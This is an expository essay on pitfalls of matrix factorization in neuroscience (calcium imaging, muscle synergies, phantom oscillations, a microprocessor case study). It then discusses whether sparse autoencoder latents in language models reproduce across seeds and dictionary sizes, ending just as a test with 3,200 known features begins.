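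When a neuron fires, the calcium level inside it rises. In calcium imaging, researchers give neurons a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises, then film many cells at once through a microscope. They treat each brief brightening of a cell, called a transient, as a sign that the cell fired.

Cells often overlap in the video, so researchers separate them with software, much of it based on NMF. The table has a row for each pixel and a column for each frame, and each factor is supposed to be one cell. Its weights show which pixels the cell covers (the cell's footprint), and its amounts show how bright the cell was in each frame. *Contextual fear memory retrieval by correlated ensembles of ventral CA1 neurons* (2020) used one such program, CNMF-E, and then checked by inspection whether each factor's shape and activity looked like those of a single neuron.

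A factor can pass that inspection and still contain some of another cell's activity. Suppose neuron A covers pixels 1 to 3 and neuron B covers pixels 3 to 5, but the software has missed B. B fires and brightens its three pixels by 6, while A stays silent. The change across the five pixels is (0, 0, 6, 6, 6), and A's footprint is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The closest fit using only A gives A a brightness of 2, the average change over its three pixels, so A appears to have fired. If the software had also found B, it would have correctly given 0 to A and 6 to B.

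Gauthier and colleagues found in *Detecting and correcting false transients in calcium imaging* (2022) that popular programs often assigned 10–20% of transients to the wrong cell. The errors arose when a program drew a footprint inaccurately or missed an overlapping cell or nerve fibre. They developed an estimator that allows for light from contaminating sources. In the example, two of A's three pixels stayed dark, which suggests that the light in the third came from somewhere else.

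Applying the correction to a recording from the hippocampus, where *place cells* fire when an animal is in a particular location, reduced the number of place cells by 15% and shifted 19% of the firing locations by more than 10 centimetres. Most of the place cells remained, so the errors do not cast doubt on their existence. The errors matter more for finer claims, such as how the cells divide up a room. Misattributing activity also makes neighbouring cells look more alike than they are, which could create false correlations between them.

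Checking the video can catch many of these errors. For *Decontaminate Traces From Fluorescence Calcium Imaging Videos Using Targeted Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2022), people replayed each possible transient and compared the bright area with the outlines of the cell and its neighbours. If the light did not match the cell's own outline, they labelled the transient false. *Network instability dynamics drive a transient bursting period in the developing hippocampus* (2022) automates a similar comparison for tissue in which nearly every cell of the main type glows. An active cell brightens in a ring, so the program looks for each cell's own ring instead of averaging the brightness inside its outline.

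NMF can also hide real activity because it doesn't allow negative numbers. If a neuron fires steadily at rest and falls silent when the animal hears a sound, its brightness drops below the baseline, and a program that allows only increases will miss this response.

### Do muscle synergies come from the nervous system?

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles. Four to six NMF factors often describe the activity of many muscles during a task such as walking. Each factor, called a muscle synergy, is a group of muscles that tend to be active together. According to one influential theory, the nervous system controls each group as a unit, so it doesn't need a separate command for every muscle.

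But muscles can also act together because of how the limb is built. Suppose one muscle stretches by 1 millimetre for every degree that the first joint turns, and another does the same for the second joint. A third muscle crosses both joints and stretches by the sum. The third muscle's change in length depends entirely on the other two, so the three lengths can vary in only two independent ways. If each muscle contracts when it is stretched, the muscles' activity will follow nearly the same pattern as their lengths.

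Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012), in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies*, used fingers from cadavers to show that a few factors can explain muscle activity even when the nervous system doesn't coordinate the muscles. They attached motors to the seven tendons that move the index finger, moved the finger by hand, and recorded how each tendon's length changed. They then calculated the muscle activity that would result if each muscle independently resisted stretching. Two factors explained more than 80% of the variation in every case. In a computer model of the leg with 44 muscles, five factors explained 80%, and the same five worked in many other leg positions. Researchers had previously taken such consistency across positions as evidence that synergies come from the nervous system.

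Pushing tasks have a similar problem. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas calculated every combination of muscle activity that would let the finger push with a given force in 16 directions. Two factors could again explain more than 80% of the variation, even though the calculation included every option open to the nervous system. The leg constrained muscle activity less. In a model with 14 muscles, it took seven factors to explain 80%.

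Kutch and Valero-Cuevas used PCA, but Steele, Tresch and Perreault (2013), in *The number and choice of muscles impact the results of muscle synergy*, found the same problem with NMF. Their computer model of the arm had 30 muscles and no synergies. For each of 1,000 directions, it found the muscle activations with the smallest sum of squares that would produce a 10-newton push. They then fitted four factors to the model's activations of the eight muscles that an earlier experiment had measured in people. The model's factors had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of the eight participants. The participants' factors had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other, which was not significantly higher.

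*Task constraints and minimization of muscle effort result in a small number* (2014) reports a similar result for walking. A model that minimised muscle effort produced four factors whose correlations with published human synergies ranged from 0.66 to 0.81. With a smaller set of muscles, the range was 0.70 to 0.92.

These models show that NMF can find synergies when the controller has none. The nervous system could still have built-in synergies, because synergies that suited the limb well might also produce activity close to the least-effort solution.

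### How the analysis changes the synergies

Steele and colleagues also found that the factors depended on which muscles they analyzed. When they used all 30, two of the four factors consisted mainly of muscles not measured in the experiment, and the shoulder's deltoid muscles no longer dominated any factor. The factors from the eight measured muscles had a similarity of only 0.52 to those from all 30, on a scale where 0 is the similarity expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

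Four factors explained 88% of the variation in 30 muscles, but an average of 98% in random sets of five, because four factors can reproduce almost anything that five muscles do. A high percentage from a few muscles is therefore weak evidence about the nervous system. Steele and colleagues found that measuring the largest muscles reduced the problem. With more than seven of these, the similarity to the full set was above 0.9.

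Filtering can create synergies too. Raw EMG signals fluctuate rapidly, so researchers usually smooth them before running NMF. Suppose muscle A is active at moments 1, 3 and 5, and muscle B at moments 2, 4 and 6. The two are never active together, so describing them requires two factors. Averaging each pair of moments gives both muscles a constant activity of 0.5, which a single factor reproduces perfectly.

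The International Society of Electrophysiology and Kinesiology (ISEK) warns that scaling also affects the results. Dividing each muscle's activity by its peak during the task can make a barely used muscle seem important. Dividing by the muscle's activity during a maximum voluntary contraction biases the results towards muscles with large activations.

Researchers also have to decide how much of the variation the factors should explain. *Enhancing Knee Joint Proprioception in Healthy Adults Through Exergame Training* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 exercise movements by 14 people. The most common number of synergies was six when the threshold was 85% or 90%, but five when it was 80%. The study used 85% and interpreted the frequent appearance of six as a sign of a stable underlying structure, although that number partly depends on the threshold.

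NMF can also misidentify real synergies. Burkholder and van Antwerp (2013), in *Practical limits on muscle synergy identification by non-negative matrix factorization*, simulated muscle activity from known groups. When the simulated task allowed only half of the possible commands, the factors were substantially less accurate. When the activity came from simulated sensory feedback, NMF never found more than four groups, even in a limb that could move in seven independent ways. This fits the theory described earlier that NMF needs samples containing some factors without others. A person who performs only one task may never use one group of muscles without another, so finding four synergies does not show that the nervous system has four.

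### The defenders' evidence

In *The neural origin of muscle synergies*, Bizzi and Cheung (2013) accept that limb mechanics can produce apparent synergies but argue that some synergies come from the nervous system. Their best evidence comes from stimulating it directly. Stimulating one site in a frog's spinal cord produces a characteristic pattern of forces at the leg. When researchers stimulated two sites together, the result matched the sum of the two patterns in 83% of cases. In monkeys, stimulating the motor cortex activated muscles in groups that matched those seen in natural reaching and grasping.

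Frogs' synergies also persisted after researchers removed all sensation from the hind leg. Without sensation, muscles cannot respond to being stretched, so Kutch and Valero-Cuevas's first explanation cannot explain this result. Their second could, because the frog still has to use muscles that can perform the movement.

The evidence from stroke patients is more ambiguous. An early study found similar synergies in patients' affected and unaffected arms, and interpreted this as evidence that the synergies were stored below the damaged part of the brain. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas pointed out that a person's two arms have similar mechanics, which could explain the similarity. A later study found that some synergies in the affected arm had merged and others had split. Merging was greater in patients with more severe impairment, and splitting varied with the time since the stroke. Mechanics would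 not easily explain these differences, but the differences show only that the commands to the muscles had changed. That could also happen if the nervous system controlled each muscle separately.

Bizzi and Cheung also compare the seven factors in the 14-muscle leg model with the four or five that other researchers had found in human walking and running. They argue that if mechanics allow seven, something else may be reducing the number. This is weak evidence because the model was pushing against a fixed object, not walking, and they acknowledge that the two tasks may allow different ranges of muscle activity.

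A learning experiment described in *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* (2013) is more convincing. Participants controlled a virtual environment with their muscle activity, and the researchers changed how the computer converted that activity into force. People adapted more slowly when the new rule was incompatible with their synergies. The computer set the rule, so limb mechanics alone do not explain the difference. The synergies could still have been learned habits rather than muscle groupings built into the spinal cord.

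ISEK's guidance notes that researchers have not agreed on what synergies mean. *Neuromuscular control* (2023) suggests that the nervous system may combine fixed groups with more flexible control. *Generalizability of muscle synergies in isometric force generation versus point-to-point reaching* (2023) found that pushing and reaching share synergies, and interpreted this as support for a neural origin. That conclusion needs further evidence, because Kutch and Valero-Cuevas's leg model also produced factors that carried over between positions.

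### Waves that no neuron produced

Neuroscientists often use PCA to summarise large recordings. It is not a sparse method, and its components usually give some weight to every neuron. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) applied PCA to recordings of 832 neurons from monkeys that were comparing two vibrations. Six components explained 69% of the variation and changed strongly over time.

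PCA can turn brief activity into waves, which Shinn (2023) named *phantom oscillations*. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains that they arise when signals are smooth or are shifted copies of one another. Suppose four neurons fire in turn, each for two moments. To keep the arithmetic simple, the recording loops, so neuron 4 fires at moment 4 and then at moment 1.

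| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Component 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Component 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

PCA subtracts each neuron's average of 0.5 and can then reproduce the whole table with these two components. Neuron 1, for example, is 0.5 plus half of each component. Component 1 is a wave, and component 2 is the same wave a quarter of a cycle later. Plotting one against the other traces a circle, although each neuron switched on only once. In longer recordings, PCA adds faster waves.

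The waves appear because the correlation between two moments in such data depends mainly on the time between them, and waves are the most efficient way to summarise correlations of this kind, whatever caused them. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) report in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* that time-shifted copies of a signal generally produce components like these, whose patterns appear in no individual neuron.

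Analysts often add to the smoothness. Kobak and colleagues, for instance, averaged each neuron's spikes over repeated trials and smoothed the result, a routine step. The components may still summarise the data accurately, but a wavy shape alone is not evidence that neurons oscillate.

### Testing the rotations in motor cortex

In 2012 Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in monkeys' motor cortex rotates during a reach. They used jPCA, which runs PCA and then looks for combinations of components that move in circles. They argued that the motor cortex is a dynamical system, in which the current activity of the whole population determines how that activity changes next, and that the rotations help to generate commands for the muscles. This differed from an older view, in which each neuron represents a property of the movement, such as its velocity.

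Michaels and colleagues simulated the older view with 200 neurons and reaches in 13 directions. Each neuron responded to the hand's velocity with its own time delay, and no neuron influenced another. jPCA still found rotations about as strong as those in real recordings. Finding rotations with jPCA is therefore not enough to decide between the two views.

To test whether the rotations mean anything more, researchers need a null model that keeps the recording's ordinary smoothness and correlations, which complete scrambling would remove. Elsayed and Cunningham proposed a general solution in 2017, treating a recording as a three-way table of neurons, moments and experimental conditions, such as directions of reach. Li's *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits* lists the three features they kept as the tuning of individual neurons, correlations over time, and correlations between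 neurons. They generated data that were random apart from these features, much as M3C simulates tumours without subtypes and AI researchers use networks with random weights. The motor cortex recordings had more dynamical structure than the random data.

Michaels and colleagues developed a related test. They swapped responses between reach directions separately for each neuron, while keeping the covariances between neurons at least 95% similar to the originals. They made 1,000 such datasets and compared the strength of the rotations.

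The results show why shuffling should preserve the covariances. Ordinary shuffling destroyed the rotations both in the velocity-tuned neurons and in a simulated dynamical system, which alone would have suggested that both sets of rotations were meaningful. When Michaels and colleagues matched the covariances, the rotations returned in the velocity-tuned neurons (p = 0.71) but not in the dynamical system (p < 0.001). Real recordings from motor cortex behaved like the dynamical system. Using a different method, Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) also found in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* that only dynamical models matched the recordings.

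This is good evidence that the rotations in motor cortex are more than phantom oscillations, but it does not rule out every alternative. When Michaels and colleagues simulated neurons that also responded to position and acceleration, the p-value was 0.09, much closer to the usual cutoff. They also warn against relying on the test with few neurons or conditions. Even if the rotations are real, signals from outside motor cortex could be driving them.

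### Applying neuroscience to a microprocessor

Nobody fully understands how motor cortex works, so it is hard to tell how close a factor model comes to the correct explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and other early computers. Engineers had already mapped its 3,510 main transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the recordings as neuroscientists would analyse recordings from a brain.

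"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied NMF to 100,000 time steps of activity in a microprocessor running Space Invaders and compared the factors with 25 signals of known purpose. Two factors matched the two phases of the clock that synchronizes the chip's operations. Another matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

These factors reflected real signals, including the clock and the read-write signal, and their names were correct. But they did not reveal the steps by which the chip processes information or the circuits that carry them out. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from temporary stores called registers to a circuit that performs arithmetic, and saves the result. The clock affects activity throughout the chip, so a method that looks for shared variation will readily find it.

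The matches may also look tidier than they were. Jonas and Kording chose six factors by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. Six factors and 25 signals allow 150 comparisons, and Jonas and Kording showed the ones that were easiest to interpret. Repeating the fit would not have revealed a problem, because their software started each time from the same calculated values instead of random ones.

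Their other methods suggested wrong explanations. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, 1,560 were necessary for all three games and 186 were each necessary for only one. These 186 perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need during start-up, though a neuroscientist might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Even an experiment that changes the system can therefore mislead researchers about what a part does if they test only a few behaviours. Some transistors also appeared to respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.

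Jonas and Kording give several reasons for NMF's limited success. They recorded only the start of each game, so many of the chip's functions may never have been used. NMF adds factors together, whereas transistors combine their inputs in more complicated ways. NMF also cannot represent the chip's hierarchy, in which transistors form logic gates and gates form an adder.

The chip should have been an easier case than a brain because it is deterministic, has only one type of transistor, and Jonas and Kording could record everything in it. But brains and chips differ in many ways, as they acknowledge, so the same methods might work better on neurons. They also think they could have learned more about the chip by controlling exactly which instructions it was running, or by knowing in advance that it contained adders and searching for them.

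## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features when retrained or retuned?

Jonas and Kording could compare their factors with chip signals whose purpose engineers already knew. Nobody has a set of known signals like this for a language model, so researchers have often used a more modest test, checking whether a second SAE trained on the same activations from a different seed learns the same latents. Many of the latents do not reappear, and the sparsity penalty distorts some that do.

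### Matching the latents of two runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,041 in another. Researchers compare the latents' directions by cosine similarity, as they do with mutational signatures. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs the latents one to one so that the average similarity is as high as possible. Suppose one SAE has latents A and B, the other has C and D, and these are the similarities:

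| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The algorithm pairs A with D and B with C, for an average similarity of about 0.83. Pairing A with its closest match, C, would leave B with D and lower the average to 0.50.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched latents between autoencoders twice, first by their decoder directions and then by their encoder directions, which determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

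How strict is 0.7? In d dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The largest of m such similarities is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above zero. The best match for one random direction among m others is therefore about:

√(2 ln m / d)

The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. The cosine similarity between two random directions in that space has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/48. If the latents were random, the best match for a given direction would have a similarity of about 0.10, or 4.7 standard deviations above zero. Real activations are not spread evenly over all the dimensions, so chance matches can be closer. The best match would exceed 0.4 if all the directions lay within the same 100 dimensions, but would reach 0.7 only if they lay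 within about 30.

A similarity of 0.7 is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Two perpendicular latents from different runs could both match the same latent in a third run. The threshold is also partly a matter of convention. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explored their data before choosing thresholds of 0.7 for SAEs trained on GPT-2 and 0.4 for SAEs trained on Gemma.

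### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same text in the same order and differed only in their random seeds, yet they shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

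Some of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72 for all latents. The latent assigned to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, no better than chance. A researcher who had trained only the first SAE would have little reason to doubt this latent. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that a description of an unstable latent may not apply to another run.

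Larger dictionaries usually have a smaller share of latents that recur across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applied Paulo and Belrose's matching procedure to an SAE with only 15 latents, and 93.3% of them matched across five seeds. But a fairly small dictionary can be unstable too. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained SAEs with 3,072 latents on a model of hospital records, and only 21% of the latents recurred across three seeds. The latent that best predicted death combined high troponin, a sign of heart damage, with a high white blood cell count. Sainsbury and colleagues treat individual latents as illustrations because so few recurred, though this one might have made a tempting biomarker.

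Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that instability depends partly on design choices and that researchers should routinely measure it. With suitable choices, they reached a consistency of 0.80 on language model activations. Their measure averages the similarity of matched latents instead of counting how many pass a threshold, so 0.80 does not mean that 80% of latents were shared.

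### Which latents reappear

A latent that is missing from one other run may still appear in many others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often latents reappeared across 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 from different seeds. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and used the TopK rule, here keeping the 64 largest latent activations and setting the rest to zero. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

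Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This looks much better than Paulo and Belrose's result, but the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to match.

They then switched off randomly chosen latents to see how much each kind mattered. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so they switched off four times as many unstable latents to compensate. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token. The unstable latents also tended to respond to more superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

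However, the most important latents are sometimes less stable than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined models in which a single direction accounts for at least 93% of the variation in the activations. With TopK and two similar designs, the 50 most important latents were shared 7 to 53 percentage points less often than the dictionary as a whole. An average over thousands of latents could easily hide this difference. The two Gemma models in the study did not show this pattern, and SAEs with the standard L1 penalty on latent activations shared 95–100% of their top 50 in every model. For another design, trained on GPT-2, adding a penalty on the size of latent activations raised sharing of the top 50 from 11% to 98% and slightly improved the reconstruction.

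Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents come from parts of the activation space that every run finds but divides up differently. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar planes. The data did not determine which axes to use within the plane, much as ICA cannot recover the original axes of two Gaussian signals.

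The evidence from GPT-2 is consistent with this. The main dimensions occupied by one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. But some overlap is unavoidable because these shared subspaces are large. The unstable directions effectively occupied about 59–65% as many dimensions as the activations have (the stable ones occupied about 80%). A subspace the size of the unstable one would contain about 60% of a random direction's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

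They also compared several types of SAE. JumpReLU, in the last row, learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| Type | Active latents per token | Variation explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

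The L1 penalty gave the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction. A strong penalty can lead every run to the same wrong answer, so this stability does not show that the latents are more accurate. But the matches in GPT-2 do reflect something the model had learned. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a copy with random weights, few latents were stable across a wide range of thresholds.

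### Can more data or another penalty help?

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even with training on 10 billion tokens.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked how little training data would be enough. They trained SAEs on between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of latents for Gemma-2-2B that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents instead of fixing the number for each token.

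| Training tokens | BatchTopK | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 million tokens, the SAEs generally reconstructed the activations almost as well as the references, but most of their latents still did not match those of the references. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned its final latents.

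At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder comparisons agreed on the partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but this agreement was weak evidence of a real match. In one example from an L1 SAE, both comparisons paired a latent for medical words, especially those about cancer, with one for mathematical expressions and code.

The study does not show how much of the remaining disagreement more data would remove, because two references trained from different seeds might also disagree. The matching rates could also be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this is very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random values, which would make them easier to match. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Its developers told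 them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, which may explain why another team matched latents between layers so successfully.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to improve stability by penalizing the SAE's squared weights, as in ridge regression. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds. With the penalty, the fraction of latents shared across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, counting only latents that were still in use.

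Much of this gain probably came from shrinking the dictionary. With 40 active latents per token, the penalty eliminated about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would have learned similar ones, but they did not test this. The starting figure of under 2% is far below what Paulo and Belrose found for a related model, so the penalty may help less where SAEs are already more stable.

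The surviving latents were somewhat more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% among latents with a valid description, but 115 of the 300 surviving latents that Jedryszek and Crook sampled lacked one.

Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by combining runs. They pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE of the original size from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had more stable latents. This method requires several training runs instead of one, and it would also preserve any error that all the runs shared.

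### General latents with missing examples

One such error is *feature absorption*. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found it in every language model SAE tested. It can occur whenever a specific concept, such as the word "short", always comes with a more general one, such as starting with S.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and its activation for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE can reproduce this activation perfectly in two ways. It can use a separate latent for each concept, each with an activation of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. Or it can use one latent that points halfway between the two directions, with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training favours the merged latent because its penalty is lower. The "starts with S" latent still responds to "snake" and "sugar",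 but not to "short".

Chanin and colleagues first demonstrated this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 was inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed towards the sum of the two features' directions.

They found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE. Latent 6510 appeared to detect words starting with S but did not respond to "short". Latent 1085 did respond, and its direction had a small "starts with S" component. To test whether this component mattered, they asked the model for the word's first letter. Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other latent. When they removed the component first, switching off latent 1085 no longer had a significant effect. The model had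 therefore represented the first letter of "short" even though latent 6510 did not activate.

Researchers usually name a latent by looking at texts where it is active, so they would miss this error, which occurs in texts where the latent should be active but isn't. A latent that seems to detect deception could fail on particular kinds of deception in the same way. Absorption was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents. Chanin and colleagues probably underestimated it because they counted only cases in which the general latent was completely inactive. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, reports that the general latent often remains weakly active.

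Retraining with a new seed is unlikely to fix absorption, because the sparsity penalty favors absorption in every run. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Allowing fewer active latents increases absorption, but in their experiments it made SAEs more alike across seeds.

### Too few active latents

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Researchers often treat it as a matter of preference, because a lower L0 makes activations easier to interpret and a higher one makes the reconstruction more accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it lower makes the SAE mix separate concepts.

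Suppose an SAE can use only one latent per text, and 80% of the texts that contain concept A also contain concept B. The two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1. A latent that represents only A leaves a squared error of 1 whenever B is present, so its average error is 0.8. A latent that represents A plus 0.8 of B has an error of 0.04 when B is present and 0.64 when it is absent, which averages 0.16. The mixed latent gives a much better reconstruction, but it includes some B for every text that contains A, even when B is absent. If B were unusually rare alongside A, the latent could include a negative amount of B instead.

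Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. This SAE still had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than one they built from the correct features and limited to the same L0 (4.88). A researcher who chose between these two by reconstruction error would reject the one with the correct features.

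With an L0 of 18, some latents were wrong but many were still correct. An SAE that started with too high an L0 and gradually moved to 11 found the right features, while one that started too low never fully recovered.

For real models, the correct L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to estimate it from the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions in the same SAE, because mixed latents tend to overlap. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that value also performed best on a separate set of more than 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may be mixtures. The similarity sometimes stays low over a wide range of L0 values, so it cannot identify an exact one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active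 too often and others not often enough, so a single L0 may not suit every latent.

These results complicate using stability as a guide. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, TopK SAEs were more stable with 32 active latents than with 80. If GPT-2 also needs a higher L0, a researcher who tuned an SAE for agreement between seeds could choose latents that are reproducible but mixed. Mutational signature analysis had a similar problem, since a program could merge several signatures the same way on every run.

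### Splitting as the dictionary grows

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the latents. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Both descriptions can be useful, so splitting isn't necessarily an error, but it makes it hard to say how many concepts a model has.

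Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which meant they had added something new. Others made it worse, a sign that the smaller SAE already represented the same information. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, for instance, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

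Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled combinations of several latents from the smaller SAEs. The sparsity penalty can encourage this even when the concepts are independent. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger SAE's representation is sparser, although "blue square" is not a basic concept in the model.

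To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. They then gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts therefore carry information about the latents, but they are not necessarily the basic concepts of the model being studied, because the second SAE has its own sparsity constraint and explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

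*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) defends the idea that a model has a fixed set of basic features. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a small SAE will recover the most common features, and a larger SAE will keep these and add rarer ones. General features that disappear in a larger SAE should therefore return in an even larger one.

They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, whereas PCA components were mostly not shared. But some general latents disappeared at a middle size and returned at a larger one.

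This is good evidence that splitting does not simply replace general concepts with ever narrower ones, but it does not fully answer Leask and colleagues. The theory requires a suitable sparsity level, which is hard to find for a real model, and about 30% of the latents did not persist. Also, a latent for Einstein could recur in every larger dictionary and still be a combination of simpler concepts.

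## Do sparse autoencoder features beat random baselines?

Agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds cannot show that a latent reflects something the language model learned, because both SAEs can make the same mistake. A null model can help here, as it did with tumour subtypes and motor cortex. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of the SAE at random values. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used ordinary SAEs but gave the language model random weights. In both studies, the scores researchers use to judge SAEs were often close to those from ordinary SAEs on ordinary models.

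### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and made each observation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four designs of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents to match the data. For each true feature, they measured its cosine similarity to the closest latent.

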